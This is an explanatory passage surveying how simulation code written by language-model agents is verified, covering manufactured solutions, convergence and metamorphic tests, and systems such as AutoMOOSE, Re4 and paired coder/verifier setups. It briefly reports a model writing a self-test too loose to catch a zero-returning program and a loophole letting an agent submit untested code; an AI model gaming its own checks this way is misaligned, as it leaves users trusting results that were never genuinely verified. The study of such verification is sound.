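In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester chooses a function and then adds a source term to the equation so that the function solves it exactly. This gives the tester an exact solution to compare against even when the original equation has no known exact solution.

For the rod with α = 1 and its ends at zero degrees, the tester might choose the steady temperature sin(πx). Without a source, this temperature would decay as heat flowed out at the ends. A heat source of π² sin(πx) replaces the lost heat. The tester adds this source to the program, runs it until the temperature stops changing, and compares the midpoint temperature with the exact value of 1. The values below come from solving the discretised equation by hand.

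| Intervals | Correct program | α 1% too small |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0083 | 1.0185 |
| 20 | 1.0021 | 1.0122 |
| 40 | 1.0005 | 1.0106 |

Each time the spacing halves, the correct program's error falls by a factor of about four, as it should for this scheme. The faulty program's error levels off near 1%. In the earlier rod example, the same bug happened to cancel the discretisation error and made the result look better. Refining the grid prevents this cancellation, because the discretisation error shrinks while the error from the bug remains.

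Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, state that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, which is the power of the grid spacing that the error scales with. They also ran blind tests to show which kinds of mistakes the method can and cannot catch. For instance, it cannot catch a mistake that only makes the solver slower, because the order of accuracy stays the same.

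The chosen function also has to exercise the code. The temperature sin(πx) does not change with time, so it is a poor test of the time-stepping. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) recommends smooth functions whose derivatives are generally not zero. Even a good function is uninformative once rounding error dominates. *OpenSBLI* (2016), which describes a program that writes fluid solvers automatically, tested schemes of order 2 to 12. The twelfth-order results departed from the expected trend, probably because the errors had reached machine precision.

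A manufactured solution cannot show that the equation is appropriate for the physical problem. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), which applies the method to a plasma code, calls code verification "a purely mathematical exercise". The test also replaces the inputs of the real problem, so it would miss a wrong diffusivity entered by the user.

### Convergence tests

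A convergence test repeats the real simulation with a finer grid or smaller time step. The NPARC Alliance's fluid dynamics tutorial *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* explains that discretisation errors should approach zero as the grid spacing and time step shrink, apart from rounding error.

Suppose three runs, each with half the grid spacing of the one before, give 1.160, 1.040 and 1.010. If the error is proportional to hᵖ, where h is the spacing and p is the order, each halving divides the difference between successive results by 2ᵖ. The differences are 0.120 and 0.030, so the observed order is

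p = ln(0.120/0.030)/ln 2 = 2

The error left in the finest run is then 0.030/(2² − 1) = 0.010. Subtracting it, a step called Richardson extrapolation, gives an estimate of 1.000 for infinitely fine spacing.

*Discretisation uncertainty estimator*, an online calculator that uses the same formulas, describes the extrapolated error as only a 50% uncertainty estimate, whereas engineers usually want 95%. *Perspective* proposed the Grid Convergence Index, a standard way to report this uncertainty that lets engineers compare studies with different refinements and methods.

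An observed order well below the expected one suggests a bug, but can also mean the grids are too coarse. Phillips and Roy (2014) stress that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only on sufficiently fine grids. This can be hard to achieve. Lockard, a NASA researcher, cites an earlier review that found steady-flow calculations often show the expected order only once the grid error is as small as 0.1%.

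The order also determines how much error remains for a given change between runs, so PhysVEC's fixed limit on that change does not set a fixed limit on the error. In the example above, the last change was 0.030 and the remaining error was 0.010. With the same change, the error would be 0.030 if the order were 1 and 0.072 if it were one half.

Every numerical setting needs its own convergence test. In the trap task, PhysVEC increased the number of DMRG sweeps, but the result also depends on how many states DMRG keeps and how many sites represent the continuous trap. Tezuka and Ueda compared rows of 64, 80, 128 and 200 sites and concluded that 200 was close to the continuous limit. When they changed the number of sites, L, they also had to change U and A, setting U = −800/L and A = 6400/L² in units of the hopping strength. An agent that changed only L would simulate a different physical system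 in each run.

### A wrong equation can converge too

The faulty rod program in the table gives 1.0185, 1.0122 and 1.0106. For these results, the formulas for the observed order and the extrapolated value give about 2 and about 1.010. Without the manufactured answer of 1, nothing in these three numbers looks suspicious. Refinement brings the result closer to the solution of the equation in the code, whether or not that is the intended equation.

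In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) show five simulations of diffusion around a cavity. Each has one fault: a wrong boundary condition, source, diffusivity, treatment of time or starting state. All five converge without a warning.

They also measured how often language models produce simulations that run but solve the wrong problem. Their benchmark has 220 written requests for simulations in MOOSE, an open-source finite element platform. For each of the three main models, about 40% of all cases ran but did not match the request when the repair loop used only error messages. The criterion for running was loose, since it included simulations that showed no error within two seconds. A simulation counted as a mismatch if it scored below 0.85 on a weighted checklist of equation terms, boundary conditions and other features.

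Song and colleagues find these mismatches with a different test, which compares the equation in the simulation's input file with the intended one. A MOOSE input file lists each term as a separate named object, so an ordinary program can reconstruct the equation and make the comparison. Giving the language model the differences reduced the share of runnable but wrong cases to between 28% and 31%.

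This comparison detects a missing heat source without running anything, but it does not assess the mesh or the solver. It allows coefficients to differ by up to 10%, so it would accept the rod with α 1% too small. Outside the benchmark, a language model infers the intended equation from the request. If it infers the wrong equation, the comparison can accept a simulation that solves the wrong equation.

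### Changing the input

A verifier may be able to predict how a result should change without being able to predict the result. Software testers call such a prediction a metamorphic relation, after *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), the report that proposed using them when no oracle is available. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) writes the relation as

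f(g(X)) = h(f(X))

Here f is the program, X is the input, g is a change to the input and h is the change that g should cause in the output. The symmetry tests above also fit this form. For the rotated ocean, g and h are both a 90° turn.

Cherian gives an example that tests a scaling relation rather than a symmetry. Rossby waves are large, slow waves that exist because the effect of the Earth's rotation varies with latitude. A parameter β measures this variation, and doubling β should double their speed. The tester runs the model twice, once with β doubled, and compares the speeds without having to know what either should be.

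In the trap task, U multiplies the number of sites that hold two particles, a number that can never be negative. Raising U therefore cannot lower the ground-state energy. If the verifier runs the full simulation at U = −4 and U = +4, a script with the wrong sign of U gives a lower energy at +4 and fails. This test works on the full 200-site system, where no exact answer is available.

The energy must also double if t, U and A all double. A script fails this test if it contains a fixed hopping strength of 1 where it should use t. A script with the wrong sign of U still passes, and one that uses twice the correct U passes both relations. The two-site case at U = −4 would catch the doubled U, because the script would give an energy of −8.47 instead of −4.83.

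*Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) says relations between outputs are usually easier to predict than the outputs themselves. It also says finding these relations takes a lot of time and labour. An agent might do some of that work. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a large study of whether language models can discover such relations, and another study that uses them to find relevant variables in scientific software.

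### A second method or program

A verifier can calculate the same quantity by another method and compare the results, since different methods tend to fail in different ways. For example, DMRG can settle into a state that is not the ground state. More sweeps may then change very little, so the run appears to have converged. Exact diagonalisation does not have this problem, so comparing the two on a small system is a useful test of the DMRG settings, though only at that size.

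If two solvers give different results for the same problem, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. The documentation for Nalu, a fluid-dynamics code, says that comparisons between codes are not considered rigorous, because the other code has discretisation and iteration errors too. Two correct solvers can also give matching results for the wrong system if both are based on the same misreading of an article.

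According to Cherian, ocean modellers rely heavily on regression tests that require a program's output to match an earlier version's to the last bit. These tests catch accidental changes but preserve any fault already in the earlier version. They are also little help with a script that an agent has just written, because it has no earlier version.

### How close is close enough

Every numerical comparison needs a tolerance, and if it is too loose, an otherwise good test can accept a wrong result. Hamdi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which GPT-5.6 Luna tested its own program for the vibration of a solid. Luna set an absolute tolerance larger than the displacement it expected, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Luna's program passed this test but then failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

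The tolerance should reflect the numerical error expected in that run. For two sites, DMRG should be accurate to many digits, so a tolerance of 0.0001% would be reasonable and would reject a script with no trap. PhysVEC's 5% tolerance is far looser than necessary for this test.

With ten intervals, the correct rod program is 0.83% off the manufactured answer and the faulty one is 1.85% off. A tolerance of 0.5% rejects both, and a tolerance of 2% accepts both. With 40 intervals, the errors fall to about 0.05% and 1.06%, so any tolerance between them, such as 0.5%, accepts only the correct program.

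When a finer run would take too much compute, a tester can make the effect of the fault larger. On two sites with U = 0, raising the trap depth from 0.16 to 1.6 changes the correct energy to −1.2. A script that omits the trap still returns −2, which is outside any sensible tolerance.

### Can language models write these tests?

Human experts wrote PhysVEC's assertions. *FEM-Bench* (2025), the benchmark that Hamdi and colleagues later extended, has language models write the tests. Each test must accept a correct reference program and reject programs with known faults. The score therefore reflects false acceptances as well as false alarms, unlike AgentCoder's accuracy figures.

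How well a model writes simulations is a poor guide to how well it tests them. In the extended version, 15 models wrote tests for 17 finite element tasks without running any code. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 82.6% of its tests meeting both requirements. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct simulation programs most often, 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can decide what to test, because the prompt named and described each test. They also cover only the faults planted in the benchmark.

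### Choosing tests that fail for different reasons

A verifier needs a set of tests that miss different faults. For five of the tests above, the table shows which of four faults in the trap script each would expose.

| Fault | Two sites, U = 0, no trap: energy | Two sites, U = −4, no trap: energy | 200 sites, U = 0: density | Mirror symmetry | More sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping counted twice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
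| Wrong sign of U | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No trap | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Too few sweeps | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | Usually |

A script with the wrong sign of U passes four of the five tests, so the number of passes is a poor measure of how much to trust it. Repeating the mirror test at ten other values of U would add ten passes without exposing the error. General checks on a finite element program can also miss the same error. In one of Hamdi and colleagues' cases, a program had a symmetric matrix and correct rigid-body motion but still failed on a distorted mesh.

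The U = 0 energy test isn't needed to detect these four faults, because it catches only one of them, and the U = −4 test catches that one too. It can still help with the repair, because a script that passes at U = 0 and fails at U = −4 probably has a fault in the interaction term.

Running time also limits how many tests are practical. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) reports that testers typically use five to nine metamorphic relations, and that running time rises in proportion to the number. The 2020 ocean-modelling paper proposes an automatic search that, after finding one relation, rewards candidates that are mathematically unlike it. A relation unlike the others may still miss bugs, and Cherian says it is not obvious which of his proposed ocean tests would be most useful for finding them.

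Planting faults in a particular script is a direct way to find out which errors the verifier can detect. For example, one edit can reverse the sign of U. If the altered script still passes every test, the verifier needs a test that depends on U.

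## How have other simulation systems built their verifiers?

PhysVEC's scientific verifier reads and runs the author agent's script, applies criteria from human experts, appears to use the same language model as that agent, and repairs the faults it finds. Other systems differ on all four points, and each choice allows a different kind of mistake. For example, a verifier that receives only the output can miss a wrong parameter whose effects look normal, and criteria written by a language model may be wrong.

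*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes agents that simulate changes in the internal structure of metals and test the results against physical laws. *Re4* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2025) uses one language model to review code that another has written. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) uses a model to judge from pictures of the running simulation whether the physics looks right.

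| Verifier | Information it receives | Source of its criteria | Same model as the author? | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMOOSE Reviewer | Solver log | Developers | Apparently | Judges |
| AutoMOOSE Skeptic | Numerical output and log | Developers | Its tests are ordinary code | Judges; a separate module repairs |
| Re4 Reviewer | Problem, code, printed output and errors | The model, under general instructions | In some runs | Judges and advises |
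| Perceptual validator | Eight frames of an animation | The model, for each task | Yes | Judges and advises |

### How AutoMOOSE writes a simulation

A piece of copper consists of many small crystals, called grains. When the metal is hot, the boundaries between grains move, so that some grains grow and others disappear. AutoMOOSE simulates this with the phase-field method, which gives each grain i its own field ηᵢ. The field equals 1 inside the grain and 0 outside, and it changes smoothly across the boundary. It evolves according to

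∂ηᵢ/∂t = −L δF/δηᵢ

F is the total free energy, and δF/δηᵢ measures how F responds to a small change in the field ηᵢ. Boundaries add energy, so the fields change in a way that removes them. The coefficient L sets how fast the fields change.

The user types a request, such as copper with 15 grains at 450 K. An Architect agent turns it into a structured plan, and an Input Writer turns the plan into an input file for MOOSE, the platform used in Song and colleagues' benchmark. The Input Writer must also convert measurable quantities into coefficients, such as L = 4M/(3w) for a boundary with mobility M and width w. A Runner agent then starts the simulation, and a Visualization agent analyses the output.

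Language models do less of the writing than this division suggests. A plugin, an ordinary Python program, contains the conversion formulas and produces the input file. Manna and colleagues describe it as deterministic because the same input always gives the same output. Physics mistakes can therefore come from a misread request or from a bug in the plugin, and the benchmark exposed two such bugs.

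### The Reviewer and the Skeptic

The Reviewer checks whether a run finished by looking for the log message that marks completion. It cannot rely on convergence warnings alone, because MOOSE can shorten the time step and continue when the solver fails, so a healthy run may contain several warnings. During development, the Reviewer also flagged three kinds of faulty input file, such as one that declared the same object twice. MOOSE had already stopped with an explicit error in each case, so these catches required no judgement about physics.

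The Skeptic decides whether to believe a finished run. For grain growth, it first checks that the run reached the requested end time, that it started with the requested number of grains, and that this number did not rise. It then checks the grain count against a known law:

1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = kt

Here N(t) is the number of grains left at time t, N₀ is the initial number, and k is the growth rate. If the law holds, a plot of 1/N against time is a straight line. The Skeptic requires a positive k and an R² of at least 0.90, where an R² of 1 means a perfect fit. For runs at different temperatures, it also tests whether k rises with temperature as expected.

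Manna and colleagues list the Skeptic among their language-model agents, but its tests are numerical rules in a Python file. This makes it unlikely to repeat a language model's mistake in interpreting a result, but it can only catch faults that change the quantities in those rules. If the plugin doubled the boundary mobility by mistake, grains would disappear twice as fast and k would double, but 1/N would still follow a straight line, so the run would pass all four tests. A run at 600 K would also pass if the user had asked for 750 K. Comparing the input file with the request would catch both errors.

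The Skeptic has stricter tests for AutoMOOSE's second application, an iron–chromium alloy that separates into iron-rich and chromium-rich regions. The equations conserve chromium exactly, so the Skeptic allows total chromium to drift by at most one part in 100,000. The free energy must fall overall, and the two regions must approach their known equilibrium compositions. In the one published run, total chromium drifted by 0.63 parts in 100,000. The lowest and highest chromium concentrations were 23.9% and 82.6%, against targets of 23.6% and 82.3%.

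A wrong energy function would shift those compositions, so this battery tests some of the material's physics. It would still pass a run with twice the correct mobility, if the run was long enough, because mobility only changes how fast the alloy separates.

### A failed run in the recovery loop

Suppose a three-dimensional simulation starts with too long a time step. The solver cannot converge, MOOSE records the failure in its log, and the run stops. The Reviewer marks the run as a failed execution. A recovery module then matches the log message to a known cause and halves the initial time step. AutoMOOSE writes a new input file and reruns the simulation.

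The module makes at most three attempts. If the original time step was 25 nanoseconds, as in the main two-dimensional example, the attempts would use steps of 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 nanoseconds. If the third attempt fails, AutoMOOSE reports the failure to the user. If an attempt finishes, it still has to pass the Skeptic.

The module is also designed to handle runs that finish but fail the Skeptic's tests. It can extend the simulated time if too few grains have disappeared for the growth law to emerge, or refine the mesh if the number of grains rises. The Skeptic never edits anything, so AutoMOOSE separates judging from repairing more than PhysVEC does.

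However, a repair can help a run finish by making it less accurate. One listed repair for failed convergence loosens the solver's tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. The solver can then stop with a larger error, which none of the grain-growth tests measures directly.

Manna and colleagues checked the module's diagnoses against real log files but left large-scale validation of the full loop on genuine breakdowns to future work. Two three-dimensional tasks in their benchmark failed because of unsuitable time steps and solver settings, and both count as failures in the published results. The developers later corrected the plugin and confirmed the fix by rerunning the tasks.

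### What the 25-task benchmark measured

The benchmark consists of 25 grain-growth requests with different temperatures, grain counts, mesh sizes and model formulations. AutoMOOSE produced a valid input file for each. Nineteen simulations completed with measurable coarsening, meaning the number of grains fell. Manna and colleagues call 15 of these credible because they also followed the growth law and passed the Skeptic's review.

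The ten other tasks failed for three reasons.

| Problem | Tasks |
|---|---|
| An alternative formulation used placeholder material constants, and the runs did not finish | 4 |
| Three-dimensional runs used unsuitable time steps and solver settings | 2 |
| Runs finished but had an R² below 0.90 | 4 |

According to the paper's abstract, two defects in the program that generates the input files caused the ten failed cases, but those defects explain only six of them.

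Manna and colleagues give two accounts of the four runs with placeholder constants. In one, the solver failed on its first step. In the other, the grains coarsened but the runs exceeded their time limit. The table of results fits the second account, since it records a positive growth rate for all four runs and an R² of at least 0.90 for three. The placeholder constants had made the mobility wrong by orders of magnitude. If the table is right, three of these runs still passed the growth-law test, and the Skeptic rejected them only because they did not finish.

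The four runs with a low R² may be false alarms. Manna and colleagues say that these runs coarsened correctly and fell marginally below the threshold. When there are few grains, their number falls in large, irregular jumps, so even a correct simulation can fit the smooth law poorly. Their comparison runs, which used human-written input files and 15 grains, had R² values of 0.750 at 450 K and 0.804 at 600 K, both below the Skeptic's threshold, and 0.922 at 750 K.

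The benchmark cannot measure how many errors the Skeptic catches, because it contains no planted faults and its definition of a credible result includes passing the Skeptic's checks. A wrong simulation that passed would therefore count as a success. The other success criteria provide little independent evidence because, like the Skeptic, they require a completed run, a positive growth rate and an R² of at least 0.90. Manna and colleagues say the Skeptic corroborates the 15 results that meet those criteria, but the two sets of rules overlap so much that they could hardly produce different verdicts.

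If someone planted faults in correct input files, the Skeptic would probably catch a wrong initial grain count but miss a doubled mobility, judging by its rules.

The evidence for the simulations themselves is better. Manna and colleagues compared 100 AutoMOOSE input files with human-written files for the same temperature, grain count and random seed. The sections for the mesh, materials and boundary conditions matched in every pair, apart from values the request had fixed. This suggests that the plugin handles ordinary cases well, but the comparison did not test the Skeptic.

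### Recovering the activation energy

Manna and colleagues describe the recovery of an activation energy as their primary quantitative validation. The activation energy Q determines how strongly the boundary mobility depends on temperature:

M(T) = M₀ exp(−Q/k_BT)

M₀ is a constant and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The growth rate k is proportional to M, so the rates at two temperatures are enough to calculate Q:

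Q = k_B ln(k₂/k₁)/(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

With the user's Q of 0.230 electronvolts (eV), growth at 550 K should be 16.0 times as fast as at 350 K. In the simulations that began with 200 grains, it was 17.0 times as fast, which gives a Q of about 0.235 eV. Across 1,000 simulations, the estimate moved closer to the input as the number of grains increased. Extrapolation to a very large system gave 0.228 eV, within 1% of the input.

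This result shows that the temperature passed correctly through the plan, the input file, MOOSE, the grain counter and the final fit. If the plugin had ignored temperature, the growth rates would have been about the same at every temperature and Q would have come out near zero. In the terms introduced earlier, the result is verification and not validation. It does not show that copper has an activation energy of 0.230 eV, because the user entered that number. AutoMOOSE would still return about 0.23 if the true value were 0.5 eV.

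It also checks the constants only partially. If M₀ were twice its correct value, both growth rates would double and their ratio would not change, so the calculation would return the same Q.

The Skeptic's own temperature test is even weaker. It checks that growth speeds up with temperature and that ln k is roughly linear in 1/T, but it does not compare the recovered Q with the input. In the first AutoMOOSE example, with 15 grains, the fit gave a Q of 0.296 eV, which was 29% too high, but its R² of 0.994 easily passed the threshold. Manna and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of grains, and the larger simulations support that explanation. The test would also have missed a bug that had the same effect on Q.

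### The AutoMOOSE ablation

Manna and colleagues ran an ablation to find out what AutoMOOSE's plugin and other agents contribute. They removed both and asked bare language models to write input files for eight core grain-growth tasks in a single call. Claude Opus 4.8 produced between three and seven valid files in each of three trials, averaging five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.3, and GPT-4o produced none. The full AutoMOOSE system produced eight valid files every time.

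These scores only record whether MOOSE accepted the file. The Reviewer and Skeptic weren't involved, so the ablation doesn't measure their value. It mainly compares a program that already contains the correct file structure with a model that has to write the file from memory. Unlike an ordinary coding agent, the models also couldn't read an error message and try again.

A valid file does not guarantee a credible result. AutoMOOSE wrote valid files for all eight core tasks in the 25-task benchmark, but only six runs counted as credible.

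### Re4: a reviewer that advises the programmer

Re4 divides the work among three language-model modules. A Consultant expands the problem statement and proposes several numerical methods. A Programmer chooses one method and writes a Python script, which an ordinary tool runs. A Reviewer receives the problem, the Consultant's notes, the code and a report of the output and errors. If image assessment is switched on, the Reviewer also receives a written description of the plots.

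The Reviewer must accept the script or request a revision. For each problem it finds, it states the severity, recommends a change and classifies the problem as execution, code structure or accuracy. It cannot edit the code. The Programmer makes the changes, and the tool runs the script again.

The Reviewer has a general prompt but no physical assertions, so it must largely decide for itself what counts as a wrong result. Cheng and colleagues kept the reference solutions for the benchmark's differential equations out of the review loop. This is closer to a scientist's situation when working on a new problem than a loop that reports the true error after each attempt.

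They tested three Programmers on six differential-equation problems, with 12 independent runs of each problem. GPT-4.1-mini was always the Reviewer. The table shows how often a script ran without an error and returned valid numbers.

| Programmer | Before review | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 84% |

The gain was almost as large when GPT-4.1-mini reviewed code written by the same model as when it reviewed code from another model. This is weak evidence about physics errors that the Programmer and Reviewer share, because when a script crashes, the error message points to the fault, and the Reviewer doesn't need to understand the problem differently from the Programmer.

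Some revisions did correct the physics. In a simulation of fluid flowing through a channel, DeepSeek-R1's first script calculated differences at each edge using values from the opposite edge. That is appropriate for a domain that repeats, but this channel had an inlet and an outlet. The script ran but gave a badly wrong flow. Later versions used only nearby points at the edges. DeepSeek-R1's average error on this problem fell from 24% to 2% over the two rounds, though other changes to the solver also contributed.

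More review did not always improve accuracy. On the Sod shock tube, a standard problem in which high-pressure gas expands into low-pressure gas, the average error rose slightly between the first and second revisions for all three Programmers. These averages include only scripts that ran, so a revision that turns a crash into a working but inaccurate simulation can raise the average.

The hardest task was flow around a cylinder, with GPT-5-mini as the Programmer. Working alone, it never produced a script that ran. It succeeded in one of 11 runs (9.1%) with the Consultant and in six of 11 (54.5%) after two rounds of review. In one failed run, the array for the fluid velocity had 221 rows and 120 columns, while the array marking the cylinder had these dimensions swapped. The Programmer fixed the mismatch after review. Cheng and colleagues judged the physics of this task only qualitatively, so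 the 54.5% counts scripts that ran, whether or not their results were correct.

These comparisons do not isolate the Reviewer's contribution, because the Programmer gets the runtime report and two more attempts along with the Reviewer's advice. They lack a control in which the Programmer revises its script twice using only the runtime report.

CodePDE's results suggest that this control could do well. In CodePDE, a language model debugs its own solvers, and Cheng and colleagues report that its share of bug-free programs rose from 41.9% to 86.2% in up to four rounds. The two systems were tested on different problems, so their figures are not directly comparable, but error messages and extra attempts might account for much of Re4's gain.

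The experiment also does not show how often the Reviewer accepted faulty scripts or rejected correct ones. Cheng and colleagues ran both revisions even when the Reviewer had already accepted the script, so the success rates compare the stages and do not reflect the Reviewer's verdicts.

Re4 gives each module only the inputs for its own task, not the full conversation. MCP-SIM, another multi-agent simulation system, instead gives its agents a shared memory to use when they correct their work. A record of earlier attempts can stop an agent from repeating a failed repair, but it can also spread one agent's misreading to all the others. To measure what such a memory contributes, researchers would have to switch it off while keeping the agents and the number of attempts the same.

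### Judging a simulation from eight pictures

Shende and Camburn built their verifier for animated simulations. One agent turns the user's request into a physical description, and another sets the parameters and writes criteria for success. A third agent writes the animation code and repairs it until it runs. The verifier then captures eight evenly spaced frames and sends them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the criteria.

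One criterion might be that a wave moves smoothly from left to right. The model marks each criterion as passed, failed or uncertain. If the total score is below the 85% target, a smaller model classifies the fault as being in the requirements or in the code and sends the feedback to the appropriate agent. The loop can run up to ten times, and an animation typically costs about $0.20 in total.

Images are useful because a validator can examine them without knowing how the program stores its data. Shende and Camburn switched to images after an earlier, numerical approach failed on electromagnetic simulations with unusual array shapes. Some serious faults are also obvious in an image. For example, when a model wrote an electromagnetic simulation in a single attempt, numerical instability showed up as a checkerboard pattern.

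Small errors are much harder to see. The 1% error in the heated rod's diffusivity, for example, would move the temperature curve by only about 1.5 pixels on a plot 400 pixels high with temperatures from 0 to 1. Eight frames can also miss motion, since an object that completes exactly one oscillation between consecutive frames looks stationary.

In preliminary tests on seven scenarios, the average score was 91%, and six of them (86%) reached the target. But the validator assigned these scores, and the system also uses it to choose the final animation. The system revises an animation until it passes the validator, or otherwise returns the highest-scoring version, so a high final score is partly a result of selection. Faults that the validator cannot detect do not lower the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code and the criteria as well as doing the scoring, so a single misunderstanding could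 affect all three.

Shende and Camburn did not run a controlled comparison with the validator switched off. Their main baseline was GPT-4's success rate of about 40%, which came from an earlier study with different problems. They also compared their system with single attempts by a model on four of their own scenarios, and judged that their system succeeded in all four while the single attempts failed in three. Their system also had several agents, automatic code repair and repeated attempts, so this comparison cannot show how much the pictures helped.

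In one scenario, a faulty criterion caused a false alarm. The scenario used the Gray–Scott model, which describes chemicals that react and spread to form patterns. Shende and Camburn considered the animation correct, but the validator scored it below the target because it expected the system to conserve energy, whereas Gray–Scott systems dissipate it. In another scenario, heat and salt mixed so slowly that the validator at first described a correct animation as static.

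An expert who knew the Gray–Scott model would not have asked for energy conservation. For this reason, Chain of Unit-Physics, another multi-agent system, has experts write small physics tests that constrain the code its agents generate. As with PhysVEC, it is then hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from good tests and how much from a separate verifier.

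## Does a separate verifier catch errors that the author misses?

A separate verifier catches some errors that the author misses. The most detailed evidence comes from Hamdi and colleagues, who had one language model write finite element programs and a second verify them. GPT-6 Astra wrote correct programs noticeably more often with a verifier than in single attempts without one, but Claude Fable 5.1 hardly improved. The experiment changed several things besides adding a verifier, and the verifiers approved 16 incorrect programs.

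### The tasks and the scores

Hamdi and colleagues extended *FEM-Bench* with 17 harder tasks, including computing the stress in a metal bar stretched beyond its elastic limit, the bending of a thin plate, the vibration of a solid and the gradual separation of bonded surfaces. For each task, the model receives the name and arguments of a Python function and a detailed description of what the function must compute, including the equations, element type and boundary conditions. An evaluation program then runs the model's finished function on fixed inputs and checks that its results agree with those of a reference program on every input.

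The description specifies most of the physics, so the tasks mainly test the numerical implementation. PhysVEC's author agent, by contrast, has to find the model and parameters in an article.

The tasks cover only 11 different computations, because several are versions of one another. For example, a plate simulation needs five helper functions, and the three plate tasks supply all five, only one, or none. Each model or pair attempted every task five times, for a total of 85 runs each.

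The simplest score is correctness, the share of runs that produced a correct program. Pass@3 is the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts is correct, and Pass³ is the estimated chance that all three are. If c of the five trials succeed, then

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3)/10

Pass³ = C(c, 3)/10

C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n, so five trials give C(5, 3) = 10 groups of three. If three of the five trials succeed, every group contains at least one success because only two trials failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the 10 groups consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%.

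| Successes in five trials | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The published scores are averages over the 17 tasks. A high Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is correct, and for a new simulation that already requires a good verifier. Pass³ matters more to a scientist who uses the system repeatedly and relies on every result.

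### Writing code and writing tests are different skills

The test-writing scores given earlier for Fable and Astra are joint test success rates, meaning the share of tests that accept the reference program and reject every faulty one, averaged over trials and tasks. If a model writes four tests and three succeed, that trial scores 75%. The table adds four of the other 13 models that Hamdi and colleagues tested. Each model wrote its programs and tests separately, in a single response.

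| Model | Joint test success | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

Astra and Argon wrote correct programs equally often, but Astra's tests succeeded far more often than Argon's. Luna was one of the weaker programmers but ranked third as a tester. Across all 15 models, programming and testing scores were only moderately correlated (about 0.46), so the best author agent may be a mediocre verifier. This is a reason to consider using different models for the two jobs.

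The test score doesn't show why a test failed, because a test scores zero whether it rejects the correct program through a mistake in its own code or accepts every faulty program. Fable scored 0% on one version of the three-dimensional vibration task and 100% on another, although both versions require the same computation. A verifier that can run its tests could notice and fix such mistakes, so Fable's 49.9% may understate its ability in that role.

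### How the pairs worked

In the paired experiment, the author agent and the verifier (the "coder" and "tester" in the study) receive the same task description but keep separate conversation histories. The author agent can run its own code up to three times before it must hand over a candidate.

The verifier receives the candidate as compiled Python. It can call the function with any input but cannot read the source code. It writes tests from the task description and runs them. The surrounding program keeps these tests and reruns them on every later candidate, so a correction that breaks something else should show up. The verifier can add new tests and rewrite or remove old ones.

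After each round, the author agent receives the names of the failing tests and written feedback, which can describe the discrepancy, suggest a cause and propose a correction. It does not receive the test code or the full output, which makes it harder to write a program designed only to pass those tests. The author agent then revises the code itself because the verifier, unlike those in PhysVEC, never edits it.

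Only the verifier can approve the final submission, and only when it has at least one test and all its tests pass. This rule closes a loophole in SimpleAgent, the single-agent system that Hamdi and colleagues built for comparison. SimpleAgent requires the most recent run to finish without an error, but the agent can then submit code that differs from the version it tested.

### One program through three versions

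The arrangement worked best in a published run where Fable, the author agent, wrote a program to simulate the stretching of a rubber-like solid without helper functions, and Astra verified it. As mentioned earlier, the program's first version matched an exact solution for uniform deformation almost perfectly.

Astra tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed seven of Astra's 15 tests. This feedback led Fable to correct the tangent, which describes how the internal forces change as points move. The solver uses the tangent to find equilibrium. The second version still failed four tests. Astra then wrote more tests, including the boundary shift described earlier, which exposed the wrong derivative. Astra removed no tests, and the third version passed all 27. It also passed the benchmark's evaluation.

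The verifier found errors that the author agent's own check had missed, but the task may not have needed a verifier. Fable had solved it in four of five single attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in two of five. Claude Opus 5 solved it in all five attempts when it could run and revise its own code in SimpleAgent, which has no verifier.

### What the pairs achieved

| Author agent | Verifier | Correct programs | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
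|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, single response | None | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Fable | Astra | 88.2% | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| Astra, single response | None | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Astra | Fable | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% |

The pairing of Astra as the author agent and Fable as the verifier had the highest Pass@3 and Pass³ in the study. It solved 15 of the 17 tasks in all five trials.

Fable improved much less as an author agent when Astra checked its work. Its mean correctness rose from 87.1% to 88.2%, or one more correct program in 85 runs. It gained two successes on the vibration of a bar and one on the rubber-like solid, but lost one on each of two other tasks. The gains brought both of the improved tasks to five successes out of five, which Pass³ weights heavily, so Pass³ rose by more than five points. Pass@3 fell slightly.

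### How much of the gain came from separation?

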